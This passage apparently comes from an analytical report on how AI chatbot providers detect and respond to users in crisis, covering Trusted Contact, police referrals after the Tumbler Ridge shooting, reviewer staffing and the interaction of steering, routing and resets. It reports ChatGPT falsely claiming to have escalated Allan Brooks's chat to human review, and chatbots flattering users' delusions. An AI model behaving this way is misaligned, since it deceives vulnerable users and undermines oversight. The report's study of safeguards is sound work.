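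Whether to end the conversation probably depends on what the assistant is doing. Ending it takes away something useful if the assistant is listening and pointing the person toward help, but if it is helping them plan, almost any interruption is better than letting it continue. Even then, a provider that can detect the harmful help can usually block that reply and keep the conversation open, with a crisis panel on screen. The Raines ask for something similar, wanting the system to refuse to discuss methods no matter how a user argues. They also write of "automatically ending and escalating" dangerous chats, and want OpenAI to alert parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. Ending a chat is much easier to defend if the person is handed over to a human.

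## Escalating to human review and outside help

Human review is the slowest of the six responses, and the only one that can bring in outside help without the user asking. Staff can dismiss the flag, ban the account, or tell a friend, a parent or the police. Human review works much better when a person is in danger than when the model is drifting. A reviewer will be too late to improve the replies if ChatGPT has been flattering someone all evening, but can still get somebody to call a user who has set a date for suicide.

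### Trusted Contact step by step

OpenAI began rolling out Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026. An adult user can name one other adult, such as a friend or sister, in ChatGPT's settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. The feature stays off until they do, so both people have agreed to it in advance. Either can withdraw at any time.

Suppose a user with an active contact writes that they've started giving away their things because they won't need them. If the automated monitor flags this as a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact, encourages the user to reach out first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

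OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* includes a sample message to a contact. The message names the user, says they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious concern, and asks the contact to reach out. It also says that OpenAI's systems may have misread the conversation, which the contact never sees, and that the contact isn't responsible for keeping the user safe.

According to the help page, a conversation goes to human review only after the user has seen a notice. That promise presumably covers only this feature, since OpenAI's staff also review conversations about violence. The notice may do more good than the alert, because it arrives within seconds and lets the user decide what their friend hears. It could also frighten someone into closing the app. Neither the announcement nor the help page explains what happens if the user removes the contact during a review.

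OpenAI aims to finish these reviews in under an hour, but it doesn't report how often it succeeds. Even after the review, the contact might not see the message until morning, so ChatGPT has to handle the conversation well in the meantime. OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

A false alarm does fairly little harm here. The user sees an unwelcome notice, and a reviewer they don't know reads part of the chat and probably dismisses the flag before any friend hears about it. The larger weakness is that people with nobody to name can't use the feature, and someone whom a chatbot has spent months drawing away from friends may have nobody to name.

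### Alerts to parents and referrals to police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes two other ways the company involves people outside it. They differ from Trusted Contact mainly in how much say the user gets.

| | Trusted contact | Parent | Police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the alert | Serious concern about suicide | Possible acute distress in a teenager | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others |
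| Who agrees beforehand | The user and the contact | The parent, who links the two accounts | Nobody |
| Warning to the user | Before the review | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| What the recipient learns | That suicide came up, without the chat | Only what they need to keep the teenager safe | Not specified |

Parents can't read their teenager's conversations, but they may get an alert by email, text or push notification if both the automated system and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Such alerts are close to what the Raines ask for in their lawsuit. The page doesn't specify how much detail a parent might need, which matters to a teenager who is afraid of their parents.

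Police referral has more stages. A classifier or other automated system flags the account, and a reviewer reads the flagged messages and the surrounding conversation and considers any pattern over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people. For suicide risk, the page describes helplines, encouragement to seek emergency help and alerts to people close to the user, but it doesn't mention OpenAI calling the police.

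One reason to require several human decisions before police visit a user is that a visit can't be undone, whereas a ban can be appealed. But each extra decision is another chance to drop a case that the monitor flagged correctly.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The conversations reportedly involved gun violence. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what happened next in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report it, because it hadn't found "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

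Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the attack, once the police had released her name.

On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Canadian police said she also injured about 25 people, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

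An attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense, so the June account might not have met the "imminent" threshold even if the reviewers had fully understood the danger. A threshold like this works poorly for people who become dangerous slowly, though it suits cases such as someone loading a gun.

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February, says OpenAI has since made the criteria more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI considers a referral. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have reported the June account under the new rules. OpenAI also promised a direct contact point for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its automated systems.

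The letter says that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so at least some of this work came before the attack. It doesn't say whether anyone reviewed the accounts that OpenAI had already banned under the old criteria. Rereading closed cases after a change in the rules would take little work compared with monitoring live traffic, and in this case it might have led OpenAI to refer the account to police before February.

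### What the lawsuits allege

Seven families of victims were the first to sue OpenAI. According to The Verge's *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI* (2026), they accuse the company of staying silent to protect its reputation and its planned stock market listing. They also say it had no real safeguards to stop banned users from opening a second account, and that Van Rootselaar followed OpenAI's own instructions for doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had apologized a week earlier for not alerting the police.

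In September, staff and students at the school filed 30 more suits against OpenAI (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier blamed the company for the suits, saying it had walked out of mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then sued as well, alleging that OpenAI had failed to notify authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

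By November there were 41 suits, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss them all. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026) reports both sides' arguments. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case didn't reach its threshold. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, since neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. It adds that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that starting in November 2025, use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three.

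If the plaintiffs are right about the two employees, the monitor's flag was correct, the first reviewers did their jobs, and somebody above them made the wrong decision. A more accurate classifier wouldn't have helped. The complaint about the police concerns how people handled that flag, though the suits also blame the design of GPT-4o, and the judge has called ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar a central issue.

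Outsiders may soon be better able to judge that decision. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI's logs of the conversations made public, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on weapons. The court hasn't ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

### How weak a flag could justify a call to the police

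One terrible case can't show where the threshold should be. For every account like Van Rootselaar's, there may be hundreds whose users write about guns or revenge, or write violent stories, and never hurt anybody. OpenAI's reviewers had to decide without knowing which kind of account they were reading.

The earlier rule for acting on a flag gives a sense of the stakes. Keep the invented values of 10,000 units for a life and 100 for the harm of a mistaken police visit. Preventing an attack that would kill eight people is then worth 80,000 units. If a visit would prevent such an attack one time in four, the benefit of a correct referral is 20,000, and referral is worthwhile when

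$$q > \frac{100}{20{,}000 + 100} \approx 0.5\%.$$

That allows about 200 mistaken visits for each correct one. By this calculation, requiring credible and imminent planning is far too strict for possible mass violence. Many people would still object to frightening 200 households for a one-in-four chance of stopping an attack, and the 100 units don't count users who stop confiding in chatbots. A provider could also choose something between a ban and a police visit, such as a fuller investigation or a second opinion from an outside threat specialist. The rule does suggest that providers should refer possible violence against others on weaker evidence than possible suicide, where a friend's phone call or a clinician can often help as much with less harm.

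### Allan Brooks and an escalation that never happened

The other well-documented case harmed only the user, and no reviewer reached a decision. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, that he had discovered a powerful new mathematical formula and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words over about three weeks. He broke free with help from Google's Gemini, according to *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025).

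In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. He found that when Brooks realized what had happened and said that OpenAI needed to know, ChatGPT promised to "escalate this conversation internally right now". Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT insisted it was. A few hours later, it told him that the chat was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

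ChatGPT had made all of this up. It could not trigger a human review or see whether any automatic flag existed, as OpenAI confirmed to Adler. Falsely promising a review may be worse than saying nothing, because a person who thinks reviewers already have the case has less reason to report it elsewhere. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of what the product can do and testing whether it describes itself honestly. A working report button would also help.

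Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team. He described psychological harm, offered the full transcripts and later asked for escalation to the safety or legal team. The first personal reply explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. The next was a general message about hallucinations that suggested clicking the thumbs-down button. A detailed report from the affected user is far stronger evidence than a classifier score, but OpenAI's process still didn't get his to anyone who could act.

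Futurism reports that Adler also ran OpenAI's own safety classifiers on the transcript, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, for instance for validating him too much. Those flags date from after the conversation, so they don't show that OpenAI ignored a live alarm. Adler told Fortune that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", which could mean that the classifiers were running without triggering anything or that nobody was running them on live chats. In either case, the technology to detect the drift existed, but no response followed.

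Brooks might not get human help today. He was an adult who wasn't suicidal and didn't threaten anyone, so none of the three routes in the table would apply to him. For a user like Brooks, the useful responses are changing the model's replies and having a support team that recognizes a serious report.

### How many reviewers it would take

A provider might want to send every user in possible danger to a human. The numbers rule this out for a product the size of ChatGPT. If $U$ is the number of weekly users, $s$ the share whose conversations need review, $t$ the hours each review takes and $h$ the hours a reviewer works per week, the number of reviewers is

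$$N = \frac{U\,s\,t}{h}.$$

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, a figure Santa Clara University also cites. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week. Spending ten minutes reading each person's messages would take 200,000 hours a week, or 5,000 reviewers working 40 hours each.

Those 5,000 reviewers would be enough only with a perfect monitor. The illustrative monitor used earlier, with its 0.1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 2 million people for review, which would take about 8,300 reviewers. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it would take about 38,000.

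The one-hour target increases the number of reviewers needed because flags don't arrive evenly. Spread evenly over a week, 1.2 million cases come to about 7,100 an hour, which keeps roughly 1,200 reviewers busy at any moment. If cases arrive at twice that rate in the evening, the provider needs 2,400 reviewers on duty then, or waits will exceed an hour when people are most likely to be alone.

Ten minutes is also too short to review the conversations where drift matters most. Brooks's transcript would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute, so a reviewer with ten minutes would see about 0.25% of it. Reviewers therefore need a summary of the history, prepared as carefully as one for a context reset.

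OpenAI describes the Trusted Contact team as small. A hypothetical team of 50 could handle 12,000 ten-minute reviews a week, or 1% of the 1.2 million. Only users with an active contact can enter the queue, which filters out some cases, but automated systems have to do the rest of the filtering.

The first cases to remove from the human review queue are those where only the model has gone wrong. Drift can be too common for staff to read every affected chat, as it was with the care assistant for older adults. Software can correct the model immediately, and staff can read a random sample later to check that it worked. The system should then merge repeated flags from one user into a single case, so that duplicates don't fill the queue. A slower automated check can rank the remaining cases by urgency. Someone with passing thoughts of death and no plan can get a helpline panel and a careful reply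 without anyone reading the chat. Staff should focus on cases where the next step might be to alert another person, because that is a poor decision to leave to software.

If the filter passes on only users who name a target, a method and a time, it will apply the same threshold that people mistakenly used and OpenAI has since relaxed, and it will apply it to millions of users whom no reviewer sees. Reviewers should regularly read a random sample of the cases it rejects.

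### China drops the human takeover

China came close to requiring more than human review. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with users emotionally. If a user explicitly talked of carrying out suicide or self-harm, a human had to take over the conversation, and the provider had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

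The final rules, published on 10 April 2026 and in force since 15 July, don't contain that requirement. Under Article 13 of the final text, as translated by the law firm City-Yuwa, providers are to respond to extreme emotion with calming messages and encouragement to seek help. If a user clearly shows an intention to attempt suicide, or is in another life-threatening situation, the provider must intervene with suitable assistance and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. The draft also listed human takeover among the things a provider's safety assessment must examine, where the final text lists "intervention".

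The regulator gives no reason for the change in the text, but staffing is a plausible one. If each takeover lasted an hour, a service with ChatGPT's user numbers and OpenAI's estimated rate of suicidal intent would need about 30,000 people who could talk with someone in crisis. That takes much more skill than deciding whether a flag is correct.

The final Chinese rules broadened the duty to contact someone in one respect. The draft required an emergency contact or guardian at registration only for minors and older people, whereas the final text requires providers to collect this kind of information from users generally. With Trusted Contact, by contrast, users opt in and a trained reviewer checks every alert. The Chinese rules don't require a human check before the provider calls the family, so a provider could rely on a classifier alone and still comply, even if it alarmed many relatives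 by mistake.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that the rules apply only to ongoing emotional interaction and exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering tools. The law firm thinks they probably don't apply to providers outside China. A violation that endangers life and causes harm can bring a fine of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small compared with the cost of a review team.

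### Privacy, silence and harm from the police

Every human review intrudes on someone's privacy, even when the reviewer dismisses the flag. A person may have told a chatbot something because it wasn't human, and may or may not find out that a human has read it. OpenAI limits reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, but other people can still end up seeing the conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI cited a US law on stored communications to argue that the logs should stay sealed, and the judge found that it hadn't shown the law applied to ChatGPT. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is separately investigating how ChatGPT used personal information in the case, and OpenAI is challenging an order to hand over documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

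The greater danger is that people will stop saying how they feel. Koko users who were reluctant to use crisis services gave fear of a police call as one of their most common reasons. Suppose that alerts reach 1 in 100 users in danger, and that each alert helps ten times as much as staying silent harms one person. If knowing about the alerts makes 10% of users in danger hide what they feel, the harm cancels the benefit. These numbers are invented, but limited capacity does keep the share of people who get an alert small, while fear of alerts can affect everyone. Voluntary enrollment addresses this well, because people who fear an alert can leave the feature off.

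Police visits can also end badly when the concern is justified. Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, reportedly came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside its software. Nolan writes that in April 2025, Taylor told ChatGPT he intended to provoke the police into shooting him. The same day, his father called the police after an altercation, hoping they would take him for a psychiatric evaluation. Taylor reportedly charged at the officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him.

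OpenAI didn't make that call, though a monitor that flagged Taylor would have been correct. A referral that included his messages might have led police to approach him more carefully, or it might have brought armed officers sooner to a man who wanted them to shoot him. Even a correct police referral could do more harm than good for someone like Taylor. The outcome depends on who responds, so a provider should find out which places have a mental health crisis team before it decides whom to contact.

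Missed danger is easier to see than any of these harms, because a death leads to lawsuits and news reports, while a person who stops confiding leaves no record. That probably pushes companies to make more referrals after a case like Tumbler Ridge, whether or not the referrals save lives. OpenAI could look for some of the hidden harm by comparing users whose flags fall just above the threshold for a Trusted Contact notice with those just below it, since the two groups are much alike. If the first group mentions suicide far less often in the following weeks, either the notice helped them or they learned to keep quiet. A voluntary follow-up survey could help OpenAI tell which.

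## Combining responses and how they interfere

A single conversation can call for several responses. Someone who hasn't slept for days because a chatbot keeps praising their theory of gravity needs the praise to stop, and may also need a helpline on the screen and a person to check on them. Most of the six responses can be used together, but some interfere with each other, usually because one removes information that another depends on.

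### The six responses side by side

| Response | Access needed | Speed | Can the provider undo it? | Who bears the cost of a false alarm | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | The model's activations | During the reply | Yes, for later replies | The user, slightly (more in fiction) | The model's behavior |
| Correcting or resetting the context | The text sent to the model | Next reply | A reminder, yes; a reset, only from a saved copy | The user, who may lose work or have to repeat a painful account | The model's behavior |
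| Routing | A second model | Next reply | Yes, though the second model's replies stay in the chat | The user, who gets an unfamiliar voice, and the provider, who may pay for a dearer model | Either, through better replies |
| Crisis resources | The app's screen and the user's country | Seconds | Yes | The user, briefly | The user's danger |
| Ending the conversation | The app's controls | Immediate | Partly, through a new chat or a branch | The user, who loses the chat | The model's behavior, in that chat only |
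| Human review | Trained staff and permission to read | Under an hour at best | A dismissal, yes; an alert or police visit, no | The user's privacy, and anyone alerted | Mainly the user's danger |

Most of the fastest responses are easy to undo, so a provider can start with them and wait for better evidence before using the others. The exceptions are resetting and ending the conversation, which take effect immediately but can do lasting harm if they turn out to be a mistake.

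### What experiments have compared

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested capping, resetting, routing and ending on the same drifting conversations. The closest studies compare ways of correcting the context, or follow a conversation for a few turns after a single change.

*Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) came closest to simulating a real crisis. It used simulated 16-turn conversations in which the user grew more distressed and finally spoke of self-harm or harming others. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion and one without. Four open models that had handled the delusions badly then replied under eight conditions. These included assessing the user's distress first, assessing the user's beliefs first, writing guidance for the reply, summarizing the conversation, and following a fixed safety prompt.

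Assessing distress first cut the odds of a more harmful reply to 0.36 times what they were for users without a delusion. For users with a delusion, the statistical model multiplies that figure by 2.69, giving 0.97, or almost no benefit. Only a delusion assessment combined with guidance clearly reduced agreement with the delusion. Summaries made the models less likely to direct users to help, perhaps because writing a summary repeated the delusion. The models apparently still read the full history, so this did not test resetting the conversation.

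When asked, the models rated the user's distress as moderate in at least 88% of the final turns, whether or not the user had a delusion. But OLMo-3-7B pointed the user to help in only 8.3% of those turns when the user had a delusion, compared with 37.2% otherwise. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also found that models can recognize a crisis without acting on it. Telling a model that the user is distressed may therefore achieve little unless the instruction also covers the delusion and what to do about it.

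A provider would need a better delusion detector than these models. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional turns, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns without a delusion. The simulated users also reacted to each reply, so the conversations diverged, and Aquilina's team left replaying identical histories for later work. The comparison left out GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 because their safety scores were already close to the best possible.

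*Prompting Against Persona Drift* also suggests that the content of a correction matters more than its timing. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, four models played a student with ADHD, and judges scored how strongly the symptoms showed, from 0 to 54. Without correction, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Fixed reminders slowed the later decline by 22% to 38%. When the monitor listed which behaviors had slipped and a second model wrote an instruction about them, the decline slowed by 87%. A flag should therefore include what the monitor measured. The size of the effect may not carry over to a drifting assistant, which takes on a character rather than losing one it was told to play.

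The fixed reminders wore off quickly. The software removed each one after a single reply. On the original schedule, scores changed by less than a point across intervals with a reminder but fell by about 5 points across intervals without one.

The effect of changing the reply itself lasted longer. In 482 simulated conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* took the first reply that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behavior, then continued the conversation twice, once from the original reply and once from a calmer rewrite. The rewrite made the next reply less concerning, and the difference lasted over five turns with no clear sign of fading. It was modest, averaging 0.41, apparently in points on the ten-point scale. Rewriting the user's preceding message instead had roughly four times the effect, judging by the test statistics.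 No provider should edit users' messages, but the comparison shows how much the chatbot's behavior depends on what the user writes next.

The two results may differ because the rewrite replaced a bad reply early, while the reminders left all the drifted replies in place. In the ADHD study, scores still rose slightly, by 0.82 points on average, across intervals with a full restatement of the character. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) therefore goes too far in arguing, on theoretical grounds, that corrections can slow drift but never reverse it while the old text remains in the context. Good replies can also lead to more good replies. In a case that *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes, a model that had offered crisis contacts kept offering them, more urgently as the user got worse.

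*DelusionEval* provides a rough baseline for judging the effect of routing to another model, because it also reran GPT-4o, which wrote about 64% of the original replies. The original replies showed delusion-promoting behavior in 86.2% of scored turns. GPT-4o's new replies to the same messages did so in 50.3%, and GPT-5.4's in 15.6%. Much of the apparent gain therefore came without changing models, partly because the researchers had selected conversations with bad replies. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is still large, and is the fairer estimate of what switching achieves. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no clear further difference. The researchers scored each new reply and then discarded it, so the study can't show whether the improvement would last.

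Anthropic runs a similar test, in which Claude continues real conversations that older Claude models sometimes handled poorly. Anthropic expects this to be difficult because Claude treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them.

Studies have mostly compared steering with written instructions. *DIAL* (2026) tested steering every token against a single instruction, given at the start of a ten-turn conversation, to include a concept. Steering kept the concept in the replies better than the instruction did. Keeping a concept present is much easier than stopping a model from agreeing with a delusion.

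### How one response can undermine another

Nobody seems to have tested these conflicts in a live product, so most conclusions about them are inferred from how each response works.

Activation capping can hide the drift it is treating, because it raises every Assistant Axis score below the cap to the cap. Suppose three tokens score −2, −1 and 4, and the cap is 1. Their average is about 0.3 before capping and 2 afterwards. A monitor that reads the capped activations can never show an average below the cap, which Lu and colleagues set near the default assistant's ordinary score. The reading would look normal once capping began, even if the model would start calling the user a prophet again as soon as capping stopped.

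The provider can instead read the score at the first capped layer, just before applying the cap. In a standard transformer, this score depends on earlier layers that capping doesn't change, so capping can affect it only by changing the words in the conversation. The size of the cap's correction then shows how much drift remains. Before switching capping off, the provider could also generate one uncapped reply, hidden from the user, and score it.

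A text classifier provides a separate signal, but it needs recalibrating on steered replies. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026) found that steering changes features of the writing besides the intended one. A second correction removed such a change 83% of the time and restored a lost feature 74% of the time, but it worked on repetition only 48% of the time.

Routing creates a different problem for an activation monitor, because each model needs its own axis. A provider has to build one for every model it might switch to and convert the scores to a common scale, for example

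$$z = \frac{s - \mu_m}{\sigma_m},$$

where $s$ is a reply's score, and $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m$ are the average and standard deviation of model $m$'s scores in ordinary chats. Otherwise, a jump in the score at the handoff may reflect only the change of model. A text classifier can follow the conversation across the switch.

Routing and context correction can also work better together. A new model does better without the old model's verbatim replies. *Contagious Fingerprints* found this for style, and *New Model, Old Habits* found it for tasks that move to a stronger model. But a restated history may repeat the delusion, as the summary result from Aquilina and colleagues suggests, so it should describe the user's beliefs without endorsing them.

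A reset or a new chat can hide earlier warning signs from monitors and reviewers as well as from the model. The system should save those signs and the monitor's past scores outside the context before clearing anything. OpenAI's safety summaries do part of this, but reviewers also need the original words because a summary can be wrong. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) calls for audit trails that record what risk a system detected, what it tried and where that failed. These records are highly sensitive, so they need strict access limits and an expiry date.

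The software has to write this record itself because a chat model can claim an escalation that never happened. ChatGPT did this in the Allan Brooks transcripts that Adler analyzed.

When a provider ends a conversation, it loses the chance to show help later in that chat. The user may close the app before a reviewer reaches the case, and the monitor will miss any warning signs that later messages would have contained. The closed chat should at least keep a crisis panel on screen and stay available to reviewers. If the user branches the closed chat, as Anthropic allows, the branch should inherit the original chat's flags.

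A pause is often better. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes a coaching tool from the US therapy company Grow Therapy. Clients had used it in 352,649 conversations between therapy sessions. A separate language model checks each message. At lower levels of concern, the tool asks the client about their safety and offers resources. At higher levels, it pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line and alerts the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

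Grow Therapy's reviewers found that the system was interrupting people who described panic-like symptoms, so the company adjusted its thresholds. Scult and colleagues, several of whom work there, report fewer unnecessary interruptions with no loss of detection, but give no figures. They also don't compare the combined responses with each response used alone. Most users of a general chatbot have no therapist to alert, and pausing the conversation could isolate them as much as ending it.

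### An invented conversation, flag by flag

Suppose Daniel, a physics teacher, asks an assistant about an idea linking gravity to prime numbers. At turn 14, the assistant calls it one of the great insights of the century. Encouraging a user's sense of grandeur is characteristic of the real cases in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). A text classifier flags the reply, and the activation score is also low.

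Nothing yet suggests that Daniel is in danger, so the provider should focus on correcting the model's behavior. If the system holds each reply until the monitor has scored it, the provider can replace the flagged reply before Daniel sees it. Otherwise, the provider should turn on capping and add a specific instruction, such as telling the model to stop ranking the theory's importance and to name a calculation that could prove it wrong. If the flag is mistaken, Daniel gets a slightly more sober physics discussion. The provider should strengthen the response if the praise returns within the next few replies. It can ease the response if the assistant raises a real objection, Daniel engages with it, and both the text score and the score before capping stay normal for about five turns.

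At turn 27, the praise returns. Daniel adds that he has slept three hours in four days and has resigned from his job. The correction has failed, and little sleep together with soaring confidence can be a sign of mania. The system should first save his remarks about sleep and work, then route the conversation to a model with a better record of handling delusions. It should give that model Daniel's own words and a restated history without the praise. The new model should ask how he is sleeping and encourage him to see a doctor and talk to someone he trusts.

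The new model should stay in place for the rest of the chat, since returning to the old one would risk the same praise for little gain. A human reviewer would be useful if the service has one for cases like this. The provider can relax its monitoring if Daniel rests or lets a colleague check the theory. Any mention of death, or of no longer being needed, is a reason to escalate.

At turn 38, Daniel writes that once the paper is out, nobody will need him, and that his sister is taking the dog. He hasn't mentioned suicide. All three chatbots in the main test of *TherapyProbe* (2026) failed when users disclosed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns, though they had passed tests with direct statements. The app should show crisis resources at once, while the model asks Daniel plainly whether he is thinking of killing himself. The provider should not reset or end the conversation at this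 point, because his answer is the most useful evidence it can get.

Software can check the reply before it appears. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) gives clinician-written rules that require the reply to name 988 or 911 when a message signals a crisis. If the system can't determine whether a message signals a crisis, it treats it as one and blocks any reply that lacks the number. A rule this cautious will often misfire, which is acceptable because an unneeded number does Daniel little harm.

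His answer should then change the response. Suppose the flag has a 9% chance of being right, that half of the people in danger say yes when asked, and that 2% of the others do (all invented figures). After a yes, the probability is

$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.5}{0.09 \times 0.5 + 0.91 \times 0.02} \approx 71\%.$$

If Daniel says no, the probability is about 4.8%. Under the $C/(B+C)$ rule, with the illustrative values used earlier, that is still just high enough to justify a helpline link but far too low for a police call. The app can then shrink the panel to a small link and keep the saved record for a limited time. A convincing explanation, for example that his sister is looking after the dog while he's at a conference, lowers the probability more than a bare denial does.

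If Daniel says yes, the system should send the case to urgent human review. If he has set up Trusted Contact, ChatGPT would first tell him that it may alert the person he chose. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour. Meanwhile, the model has to keep talking to him, encourage him to call 988 or emergency services, and refuse to help with methods. A method within reach, a planned time, or silence after he says yes would justify moving faster. If he says that his sister has arrived and he has put the tablets out of reach, the reviewer can hold off on outside help while the panel stays up. A calmer tone alone is weaker evidence, because he may have learned to say less after being told that his contact could be alerted.
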